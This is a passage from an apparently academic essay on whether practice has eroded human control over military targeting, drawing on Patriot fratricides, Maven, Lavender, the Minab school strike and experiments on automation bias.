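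Patriot's record looks much worse when measured per engagement than per sortie. Two of its eleven American engagements in the 2003 invasion hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent, a rate the Army called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The low rate per sortie helps explain why crews had come to trust Patriot, even though the rate per engagement is a reason not to trust it when it recommends firing.

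Selection matters less when the investigations are used to learn about ordinary practice. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the same sort of training as other Patriot crews, and its battery ran the same software. Investigators recorded the training and software only because people had died, but both would have been the same if the Tornado had landed safely.

### How automatic mode became ordinary

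When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. Designers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would accept a high risk of error, and few friendly aircraft would be flying where Safeguard intercepted missiles. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley took part in early studies that recommended against using automatic mode for ordinary air defence because the software handled unusual situations poorly.

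In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for operators to manage each step. The Army believed that Patriot had been highly successful, but a congressional report later concluded that the system had downed fewer than 9 per cent of the Scuds. Stories circulated of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything.

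In about twenty years, a mode that official guidance had ruled out became the usual way to run a battery, and instructors taught crews to trust it. This is close to the sequence that Bode and Huelss propose, in which a technical choice becomes a routine and then a standard, and it is better evidence than anything they offered in 2018. No campaigner promoted the change, and the Army doesn't seem to have decided in general that operators should matter less. Hawley writes that developers and users "edged into" the situation. In this one army, practice seems to have produced a procedural norm of trusting the machine.

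The case is less clear as evidence of a norm about human control. Crews apparently trusted Patriot because they thought it was reliable, and they could believe that and still think a person ought to correct the machine when it is wrong. The shootdowns allow a test because they showed the Army that its trust had been misplaced.

### What changed after 2003

The quickest and most drastic change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get that authorisation. In Hawley's view, the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, and no battery fired again during the invasion. The Air Force still had this authority in 2017.

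Over the following years, the Army added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. It put situations like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators how to check the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong.

The Army also tried to change who decides to fire. It concluded that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements, so it designed a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship, where more people with a fuller picture would make the decision. The Army ran an operational test of the centre and new software in 2006. Hawley's team saw simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003, which he calls "all-too-frequent", and many of the same human errors. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new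 software than the existing standard provided. The formal request to release the software barely addressed these problems.

By 2017, training was not much longer, and people were still routinely reassigned before they became proficient. Similar incidents occurred in tests of later software when events did not follow the script.

These changes restored people's authority over Patriot more than their ability to use it well. The Air Force's rule required someone outside the battery to authorise every launch, which gave humans a larger formal role than they had before the war. Operators learned to be more sceptical, but they still had too little training and practice to know when their scepticism was justified. The authorisation rule works while enemy missiles are rare, but in a heavy attack commanders would have to relax it or lose much of Patriot's protection.

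### Whether anyone reconsidered the operator's role

Bode and Watts acknowledge the tactical changes, but they conclude that states have accepted a compromised human role, partly because they find no "fundamental reflection" about further automation. Some of Hawley's evidence supports them. The American military says it keeps such systems under "positive human control", but nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and Hawley says officials are satisfied with little more than a "warm body" at the console. The statute he cites for this requirement is narrower than Bode and Watts suggest. It concerns strategic defences against ballistic missiles early in their flight, a role Patriot does not have, so its lack of effect on Patriot is weaker evidence that officials made a legal duty meaningless.

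American officials did, however, publicly reconsider the operator's role. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. It called for "more operator involvement and control", with changes to the software, displays and training. According to Hawley, it also recommended moving towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. The Army's own board of inquiry thought Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training. People who considered a reduced human role appropriate would have had no reason to raise these objections.

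The Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the engagement after the missile was launched. If deferring to the system had been the accepted standard, he would have had a good excuse. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair because the director had done what the Army trained him to do. The Army seems to have taught its crews to trust the system and then faulted an officer for not stopping it.

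Bode and Watts can explain this by pointing out that operators may get the blame for other people's failures. That is a serious criticism of the Army, and it also fits the Iranian case, where officials attributed the disaster to human error. But blaming an operator for failing to intervene only makes sense if people still expect operators to intervene. Officials could therefore still appeal to the old standard, even though the Army had not given its crews the means to meet it.

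The *Vincennes* inquiry is harder to use as evidence for or against a norm of reduced human control. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that investigators faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he gave Rogers. Crowe held that Rogers had acted prudently on what he knew, and in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the defence secretary ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure. The Navy spent seven years on research that included human factors, and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. It did not enlarge the human role, but that role had not been small, since people had identified the aircraft, misreported its altitude and decided to fire.

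Hawley offers an explanation for why the problems with Patriot persisted after the Army had recognised them. When a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the programme manager must submit a plan to fix it, and an evaluator monitors progress. The evaluator can also report faults in training to the command responsible, but cannot order it to respond. Testers also treated the operators' performance as secondary, and by the time they tested a system it was nearly finished, and there was seldom time or money to redesign it. An army organised in this way will tend to repair software and neglect crews, even if all its officers want operators to have more control.

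Bode could answer that such an organisation reflects a judgment about what is important. This is partly right, since the Army could have changed its rules but decided for years that other things came first. But giving something low priority is different from believing that its absence is right. The American record supports the claim that practice eroded human control and made the erosion hard to reverse, but not the further claim that the people responsible came to see the result as appropriate. It is also the record of only one country, whose investigations are unusually accessible.

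### The case for a smaller human role

Some people who know these failures well still think a small human role can be the better choice. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who insist on approving each engagement, or who supervise too closely, could be overwhelmed and let missiles through. The Defense Science Board likewise says heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic operation that it criticised in Iraq. During the invasion, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties.

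On this view, adding a human supervisor may be the worst compromise. Hawley describes a "dangerous middle ground", in which the machine is too unreliable to leave alone but works well enough that its supervisors lose the ability to correct it. A military could avoid this by giving supervisors more to do and training them better, or by improving the machine until it needs no supervision. The second option may be the only feasible one in a saturation attack, and a government that chose it after weighing the risks would be reducing human control deliberately.

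The choice depends on the mixture of friends and enemies in the sky, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 flights and recognises every real missile. With 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, as in Iraq, it would raise about 4.1 false alarms and nine real ones. The share of alarms that concerned friends would be

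4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31 per cent.

If 100 missiles arrived while 100 friendly aircraft were in the air, the same system would raise an average of 100 real alarms and 0.01 false ones, so only about one alarm in 10,000 would be false. An operator's stopping to question each alarm would help in the first situation but would probably lead to deaths in the second. The error rate is invented, but the conclusion holds for any system that makes rare mistakes.

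The calculation supports automation in heavy attacks, but it is also the basis for Bode and Watts's best reply. The Army used automatic mode in Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Hawley says the Army had adopted Safeguard's way of operating without thinking critically about how Patriot's situation differed. If the Army had considered the choice carefully, it would have issued instructions about when to use automatic mode and made sure crews knew its faults. The original 1984 guidance was a considered choice against automatic mode.

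When nobody has time to approve individual shots, people can still exercise control earlier, as Ekelhof describes, for example by closing the airspace to civilian flights or setting return routes for friendly aircraft. These limits can fail, but they may be the only control available against a salvo of fast missiles, when an extra operator with a veto would add little.

If governments have knowingly accepted less human control in such attacks, they may share a norm that permits it. That norm would be narrower than the one Bode describes, since it would apply only where speed leaves no alternative. Officers and engineers would have developed it intentionally, through private deliberation rather than the public persuasion that Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

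## Reports on decision-support systems in war

An air defence crew has to decide before the missile arrives, but officers who plan to bomb a building usually face no such deadline, because a building stays where it is. If they still spend only moments on each target, the speed of the enemy's weapons cannot be the reason. Reports of such haste would therefore be evidence for the broad norm that Bode describes, and not just for a narrow exception for emergencies.

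Her argument also applies beyond weapons, to decision-support systems. The armed forces that use them say a person approves every strike, but by then the software has influenced which targets that person sees, what they know about those targets and how many others are waiting for review.

The most recent case, and one of the best documented, is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible without it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000.

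### One target from data to approval

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir then took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Judging by CSIS's figures, about 80,000 people now use it.

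Suppose that the target is a missile launcher on a truck. Public demonstrations of Maven and the descriptions of it by CSIS and others suggest roughly this sequence:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Combines data from many sources (179 at US Central Command in 2024) | Decide where drones and satellites look |
| Detecting | Filters the images and draws a yellow box around possible targets | Look mainly at what is in the boxes |
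| Identifying | Proposes a label, such as "launcher" | Confirm or reject the label |
| Prioritising | Ranks the truck among other targets | Set the priorities and can change the order |
| Choosing a weapon | Proposes and ranks aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose one |
| Approving | Displays the assembled information | Order the strike or refuse |
| Assessing | Shows images of the result | Judge the damage and whether to strike again |

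The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, mentions reports that the Pentagon has also used AI in Iran to evaluate whether strikes are legal. If so, the Pentagon has used software for work that is the responsibility of military lawyers.

An officer who approves strikes can reject a truck that software has labelled a target, but will find it much harder to notice a launcher the software missed, or to learn that the label depended on one blurred image. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that militaries chain several algorithms together, so the flaws of one feed into the next. If detecting the truck, labelling it and linking it to an enemy unit were each 90 per cent reliable, and errors were independent, all three steps would be correct in about 73 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). People can catch errors between steps,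 but only if they consult something other than the software's own output.

Commanders have always relied on staff to filter their information, though. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, says in Schogol (2026), *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that his forces left much of their information unused because they had too few analysts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Maven, has said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that gathered the data could leave far more time for judgment.

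Whether it does depends on what commanders do with the time saved. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each work 12 hours a day and have to deal with 1,000 targets, the average time available per target is

20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes.

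With 2,000 people, it would be 24 hours of staff time. These figures only illustrate the choice facing a more efficient headquarters, because the number of people who reviewed targets in Iran is not public. Such a headquarters can examine each target more carefully, strike more targets or reduce its staff.

Vision of Humanity reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, for the Maven exercises. This rate is for the whole cell, so it can't be compared directly with the time a Patriot crew has. Twenty people working separately would have 72 seconds for each decision, and not every tactical decision is an approval to kill somebody. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an exceedingly small window to review a target, but he gave no figure.

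### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had taken the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

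Many people at first suspected that AI was to blame for the school strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing rejected this. They said the base had probably been on a list that analysts had compiled by hand over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find moving or unknown targets. Software that compared old and new satellite images might even have detected the school's new walls and separate entrance.

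In a later CNN story carried by KEYT, sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings in military databases that the intelligence was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), those warnings were built into the Pentagon's own software for developing targets. If this is right, commanders overrode software warnings that were correct, which is the opposite of automation bias.

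In September Bloomberg published its own investigation, based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises it. The officials named overreliance on AI as one cause among several. Some staff at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it had not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that looks for errors human reviewers have missed.

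The detail about what staff expected best supports Bode's argument. Some people assumed that software was checking how old the intelligence was, and perhaps checked less carefully themselves, though nobody seems to have decided to give software that job. A human task can disappear in this way without anyone approving the change, much as the Army "edged into" relying on Patriot's automatic mode. But a mistaken belief about what a program does is not a norm, and the officials who described it to Bloomberg called it a failure.

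Other causes had little to do with software, and each could have led to the same strike even if officers had planned it on paper. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. An analyst had noticed the changes to the compound in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main database.

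Maven may have contributed mainly by making it possible to attack 1,000 targets in a day, which left less time for each. Even this is uncertain, because a base already on the list might have been among the first targets of a slower campaign. The Pentagon's report could help settle this, but the Pentagon had not released it by late November 2026.

### Earlier strikes with Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in which the software's effect is clearer. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected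 his claim.

This is one of very few reports to indicate what would have happened without the software, since people had overlooked the vehicle, though they might still have spotted it a minute later. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was to conclude that its passengers were enemies. The commander made that judgment, but he had to make it in the middle of a raid, about a vehicle the software had just shown him. Testing how accurately Maven recognises vehicles would not reveal this kind of mistake.

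Shabibi also compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. He finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians, which was worse in the later period. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, which could by itself have raised the number of deaths, and which strikes used Maven is still secret. For these reasons, the comparison cannot show that Maven made strikes more dangerous, though it counts against the claim that Maven made them safer.

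### Gospel and Lavender

Unlike the American reports, the reports from Gaza include a figure for how long an officer spent on a decision. It comes from Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, for which he interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. Bode cites the article as evidence that decision-support systems can turn people into cogs.

The officers described two systems. The Gospel proposed buildings to bomb. Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The army began to rely on it heavily after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man,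 and that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The true number could be higher or lower, because it depends on whom the army counted as a militant and how high a rating it required, and commanders could change both.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently. This denial conflicts with the officers' testimony on whether the software rated people. Their accounts of the examinations could both be true, since officers may skip an examination that the rules require. The six officers were anonymous and may not have known how other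 units worked, but they told similar stories, and several implicated themselves.

Time pressure alone does not explain the 20-second checks. Checking 37,000 names at that rate takes about 206 hours. If each check took an hour, 100 officers working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days, and the war lasted far longer than that. A suspect might be at a known address only briefly, but officers could have checked who he was beforehand. The army seems to have chosen to put few people on the task, or to attack before they could finish it.

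Other choices by commanders had an even greater effect on who died. According to Abraham's sources, the army allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant, and often bombed suspects at home, where their families were. A flawless list and an hour of review would not have saved those families. Under the same rules, the army would also have killed many civilians using a handwritten list, though probably more slowly.

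Still, the software and the commanders' choices are hard to separate fully. Commanders cannot get thousands of targets if analysts take days to find each one. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Lavender and the Gospel removed a practical obstacle to a faster campaign, though they did not make anyone want one. The only check left on each name was the one the army chose to require.

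One officer's complaint that he was only a stamp is also evidence about norms. He evidently thought a human reviewer ought to contribute more, so the practice governed his conduct even though he did not accept it as right.

### Delta and Avengers in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces often have a better reason to hurry, because a gun or vehicle can move or open fire while officers deliberate. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* says that arranging fire on a target could once take 15 to 20 minutes. Delta, the system Ukrainian units use to share battlefield information, now uses software called Avengers to search more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry says Avengers identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment and can save analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spend on images.

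These are a government's claims about its own product, and the 70 per cent measures only how much of the enemy's equipment the software finds. A program could find nearly all of it by marking every vehicle in view. The share of marks that are mistakes, such as a civilian lorry or a Ukrainian tank, is at least as important to the person who approves the attack, and the ministry does not give it.

The ministry says that a human always makes the final decision and that it limits a system's autonomy according to how serious an error would be. Developers must accept ethical requirements to receive grants from Brave1, the government's defence technology programme. This condition could support human control and is more concrete than a general declaration. The ministry doesn't say how long the person usually has to decide or how often they refuse.

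### A decision that people share with software

Anna Nadibaidze, Ingvild Bode and Qiaochu Zhang reviewed reports of this kind in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024). They found that militaries were likely to use such software in several connected ways at different stages of targeting. In a 2025 policy note that draws on the review, Bode regards the American, Ukrainian and Israeli cases, the most widely reported, as representative because they are so diverse. Their diversity does not make them representative, because journalists write about large wars and dramatic failures and have much less access to the Chinese or Russian armed forces.

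Bode concludes that people and software share a decision-making space in which control does not run only from people to software. She sets out the theory behind this in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). She defines human agency as the capacity to make reasoned choices and act on them, and argues that agency in a headquarters is *distributed*, arising from the interaction of people and machines and not belonging wholly to either.

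Bode argues that handing a task to a machine also changes the tasks left to people. This challenges a common military view that people and machines have fixed strengths, so planners can give each the tasks it does best. British doctrine, for example, refers to what humans and machines are each "best at". An analyst who no longer searches the video herself may lose the familiarity that would have let her recognise a wrong label. Besides automation bias, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory, Bode mentions *action bias*, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. A screen that shows a target and three ways to strike it makes action easy, and may not include waiting as an option.

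Bode places practices on a spectrum according to whether they leave more room for human or for machine agency. Software may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend what to do, and a recommendation generally leaves the user less to work out. Because the spectrum has no scale, nobody can yet use it to establish that a Maven user has less agency than a planner who received a typed list in 1991. The planner's decision, too, was distributed among hundreds of people she never met.

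The comparison with a human staff is the hardest objection to the idea of a shared space. Bode's best answer is that the planner could phone the analyst and ask why a building was on the list. The analyst could say that she did not know, which Bode notes AI systems tend to be unable to do. She would also bear some responsibility for her answer. Good design can reduce these differences, for instance by showing the evidence for a label and the age of that evidence. Minab also suggests that people can ignore a warning from the software.

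The word "shared" could also obscure the role of commanders. Those who tell a program to find more targets, or decide that one officer will check dozens of people a day, have a great deal of agency even if the officer has little. Bode still treats people as the ultimate decision-makers, so she does not excuse the commanders. But researchers who study only the officer and the screen can easily miss them.

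### How far the reports can be trusted

Almost all of this evidence comes from people with something to gain or lose. The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than a dozen people about Minab and the use of AI in Iran, all anonymously. Such sources may want to protect their careers, their service or a supplier. If they all heard the same account at work, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

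Official statements need just as much care. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn statement that AI had helped American forces use 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in four days. According to C4ISRNET (2026), he was crediting Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, and the government filed the statement to support its effort to end a lawsuit against a Musk-owned power plant that supplies Grok's data centres. He therefore had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. CSIS, by contrast, says that Anthropic's Claude has so far powered Maven's language features. Both accounts could be true if the forces used several tools, but neither describes what the AI contributed to a particular strike.

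Developers' claims mostly concern speed, because speed is easy to measure. CSIS writes that Maven can make decisions faster without loss of rigour, but the exercise it cites compared how much work two cells could do, not how often they were wrong. According to another Brennan Center publication, many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools have made things better or worse.

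The best way to isolate the software's effect would be to have trained staff assess similar targets with and without it, under the same rules and deadlines, and compare their errors and the questions they asked. No army has published such a comparison from a war. The reports are good evidence that software now shapes many decisions to use force and reasonable evidence that some approvals are hasty, but much weaker evidence that the software caused the haste.

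### Loud controversy and silent norms

Decision-support systems have provoked protests since 2018, which counts against Bode's description of the norm of reduced human control as having emerged largely in silence. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in March 2026 with questions about AI and the Minab strike. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for reform and accountability. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

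Bode can reply that the practice came first. Maven was in use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, before Google's employees protested, and its part in the Barisha strike became public only in 2026. Criticism has not slowed Maven much either. Nine days after the Minab strike, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make it a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

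But Feinberg's memo also counts against Bode's claim that the present norm is unintended. The memo called for AI-enabled decision-making to become "the cornerstone" of American command and control, and a minister or general who issues such an order is adopting the practice deliberately. Bode's claim is plausible for a setting that engineers chose in the 1970s, but much less so for a policy that leaders announce and fund. Those leaders may not intend poor human control, but they have heard the warning that it could result.

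The officials' answers, like STM's reply about the Kargu-2, fit Wiener's idea of neglect better than the idea that a new norm has replaced the old one. The Israeli military said that analysts examine each target independently, and did not argue that 20 seconds is enough. Ukraine's ministry says that a human decides. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Schogol that the standard is whether people retain "appropriate human judgment".

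Those who build and use these systems do seem to agree that a person has to approve the strike. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in Maven, but in 2026 it refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and on mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's restriction on weapons thus ruled out removing human approval but allowed software that helps to choose the target. This supports part of Bode's argument, because a person can satisfy a rule that only requires approval without properly reviewing the strike. Critics now dispute this part in public, and neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli army has said how short a review would be too short.

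## Experiments and surveys

A hasty review would matter less if the reviewer still caught most of the software's mistakes. Reports from wars seldom show whether reviewers catch them, because outsiders rarely learn which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers choose which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how often people accept those.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. In the opposite tendency, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*, people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment, even with evidence that the machine is more reliable. If human control becomes nominal because people defer to machines, automation bias should be common and algorithm aversion rare.

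### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

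Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. With two possible answers and random advice, the adviser contradicted them about half the time. So they switched to the adviser's answer in at most about 46 per cent of disagreements, assuming that hardly anyone changed an answer the adviser had confirmed.

Knowledge of AI made a modest difference. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Half the advice was correct, so switching was sometimes right, and these percentages measure reliance on the AI more than bias towards it.

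Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see that the advice was wrong. After adjusting for skill at the task, knowledge of AI and other differences, they estimate that the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

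The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in development, whether it was an AI or a human. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the cadets' better judgment, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right. The civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this difference, but it cannot account for the three years between the two surveys, during which many people first used a chatbot.

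Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment with cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Cadets are not yet officers, and Kahn and colleagues want others to repeat the experiment with sergeants and with officers in mid-career or later. They also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which American military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used and overseen.

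### A robot that answers at random

People deferred far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong, but did not say that its answers were random.

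When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67.3 per cent in the second, with 423. In the second experiment, their accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41.3 per cent after a disagreement, worse than guessing. Results were similar whether the robot was a talking humanoid or a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

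The task was so hard that participants were on average only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers. Nobody told them afterwards whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not find out that the robot was useless. An operator who sees only the software's label is in a similar position. But Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their result may show how readily unsure people accept any second opinion. The participants were also civilians, and the researchers stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

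### Too little trust

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. By their count, cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

The aversion figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets judged five easier aircraft each, with AI advice in four-ninths of the rounds, which makes

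236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 rounds.

The percentages for cadets are based on 516 rounds. Leaving out the rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet should have removed about half of them, so those rounds seem to have been included. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer was counted as averse to algorithms.

If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, the AI correctly contradicted them about 60 times, and they accepted about half of those corrections. It wrongly contradicted them about 200 times, and they gave way in a tenth of those cases. On this rough estimate, the cadets still trusted the AI too little, but by much less than the published comparison suggests.

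Aversion to automation complicates the simple account in which machines reduce human control. An operator who dismisses a correct warning has kept control, but her ship may sink as a result. Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as an example. They wrongly say that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew did disregard the system's correct altitude data.

These experiments may nevertheless understate how much people defer to machines in service. Participants in all of them formed their own judgment before they heard the machine's, whereas a Patriot operator starts with an icon that the software has already labelled. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate first as a remedy for overtrust. The machine's advice was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more errors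 of this kind when automation is consistently very accurate. No participant worked for months with a machine that was almost always right, and none of the experiments measured errors of omission.

Soldiers may also defer to an algorithm because the army orders them to. If procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than is warranted, Kahn and colleagues would blame the organisation rather than individual bias. The Patriot crews' trust came at least partly from the organisation, because instructors had taught it. A twelve-minute experiment on strangers shows how people react to advice, but not what a unit expects of its members.

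### What changes support for autonomous weapons

The practice-based account also requires that people come to regard a reduced human role as proper because they are used to it. Most related research measures public opinion on fully autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed them.

Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the aircraft experiments, asked a version of Carpenter's question in a 2016 study. Without any context, 48 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support rose when he told people that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that he had given respondents reasons to support the weapons but none to oppose them, such as malfunctions or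 civilian deaths. In her view, he had measured when people set their moral beliefs aside for practical reasons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than the alternatives, and that he claimed only that opposition depends on context.

Both accept that framing changes people's answers. But a respondent who reads that a weapon will save soldiers has been given an argument for it, whereas Bode and Huelss describe acceptance that grows without argument. Horowitz's result therefore fits better with the theory of norm entrepreneurs, who spread norms by persuasion, though here the persuasion favours the weapons.

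*AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, comes closer to testing whether practice spreads acceptance. Respondents became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that other countries were already developing them. News about allies had the same effect as news about rivals. The result for allies reveals more about norms, because an ally's weapons are less frightening than a rival's. Some respondents may have reasoned that weapons built by friendly democracies must be acceptable, but they may equally have wanted their own country to keep up.

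Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Respondents could evidently want their own side to have a weapon and still want limits on it. That looks more like reluctantly accepting the weapon as necessary than believing it is proper.

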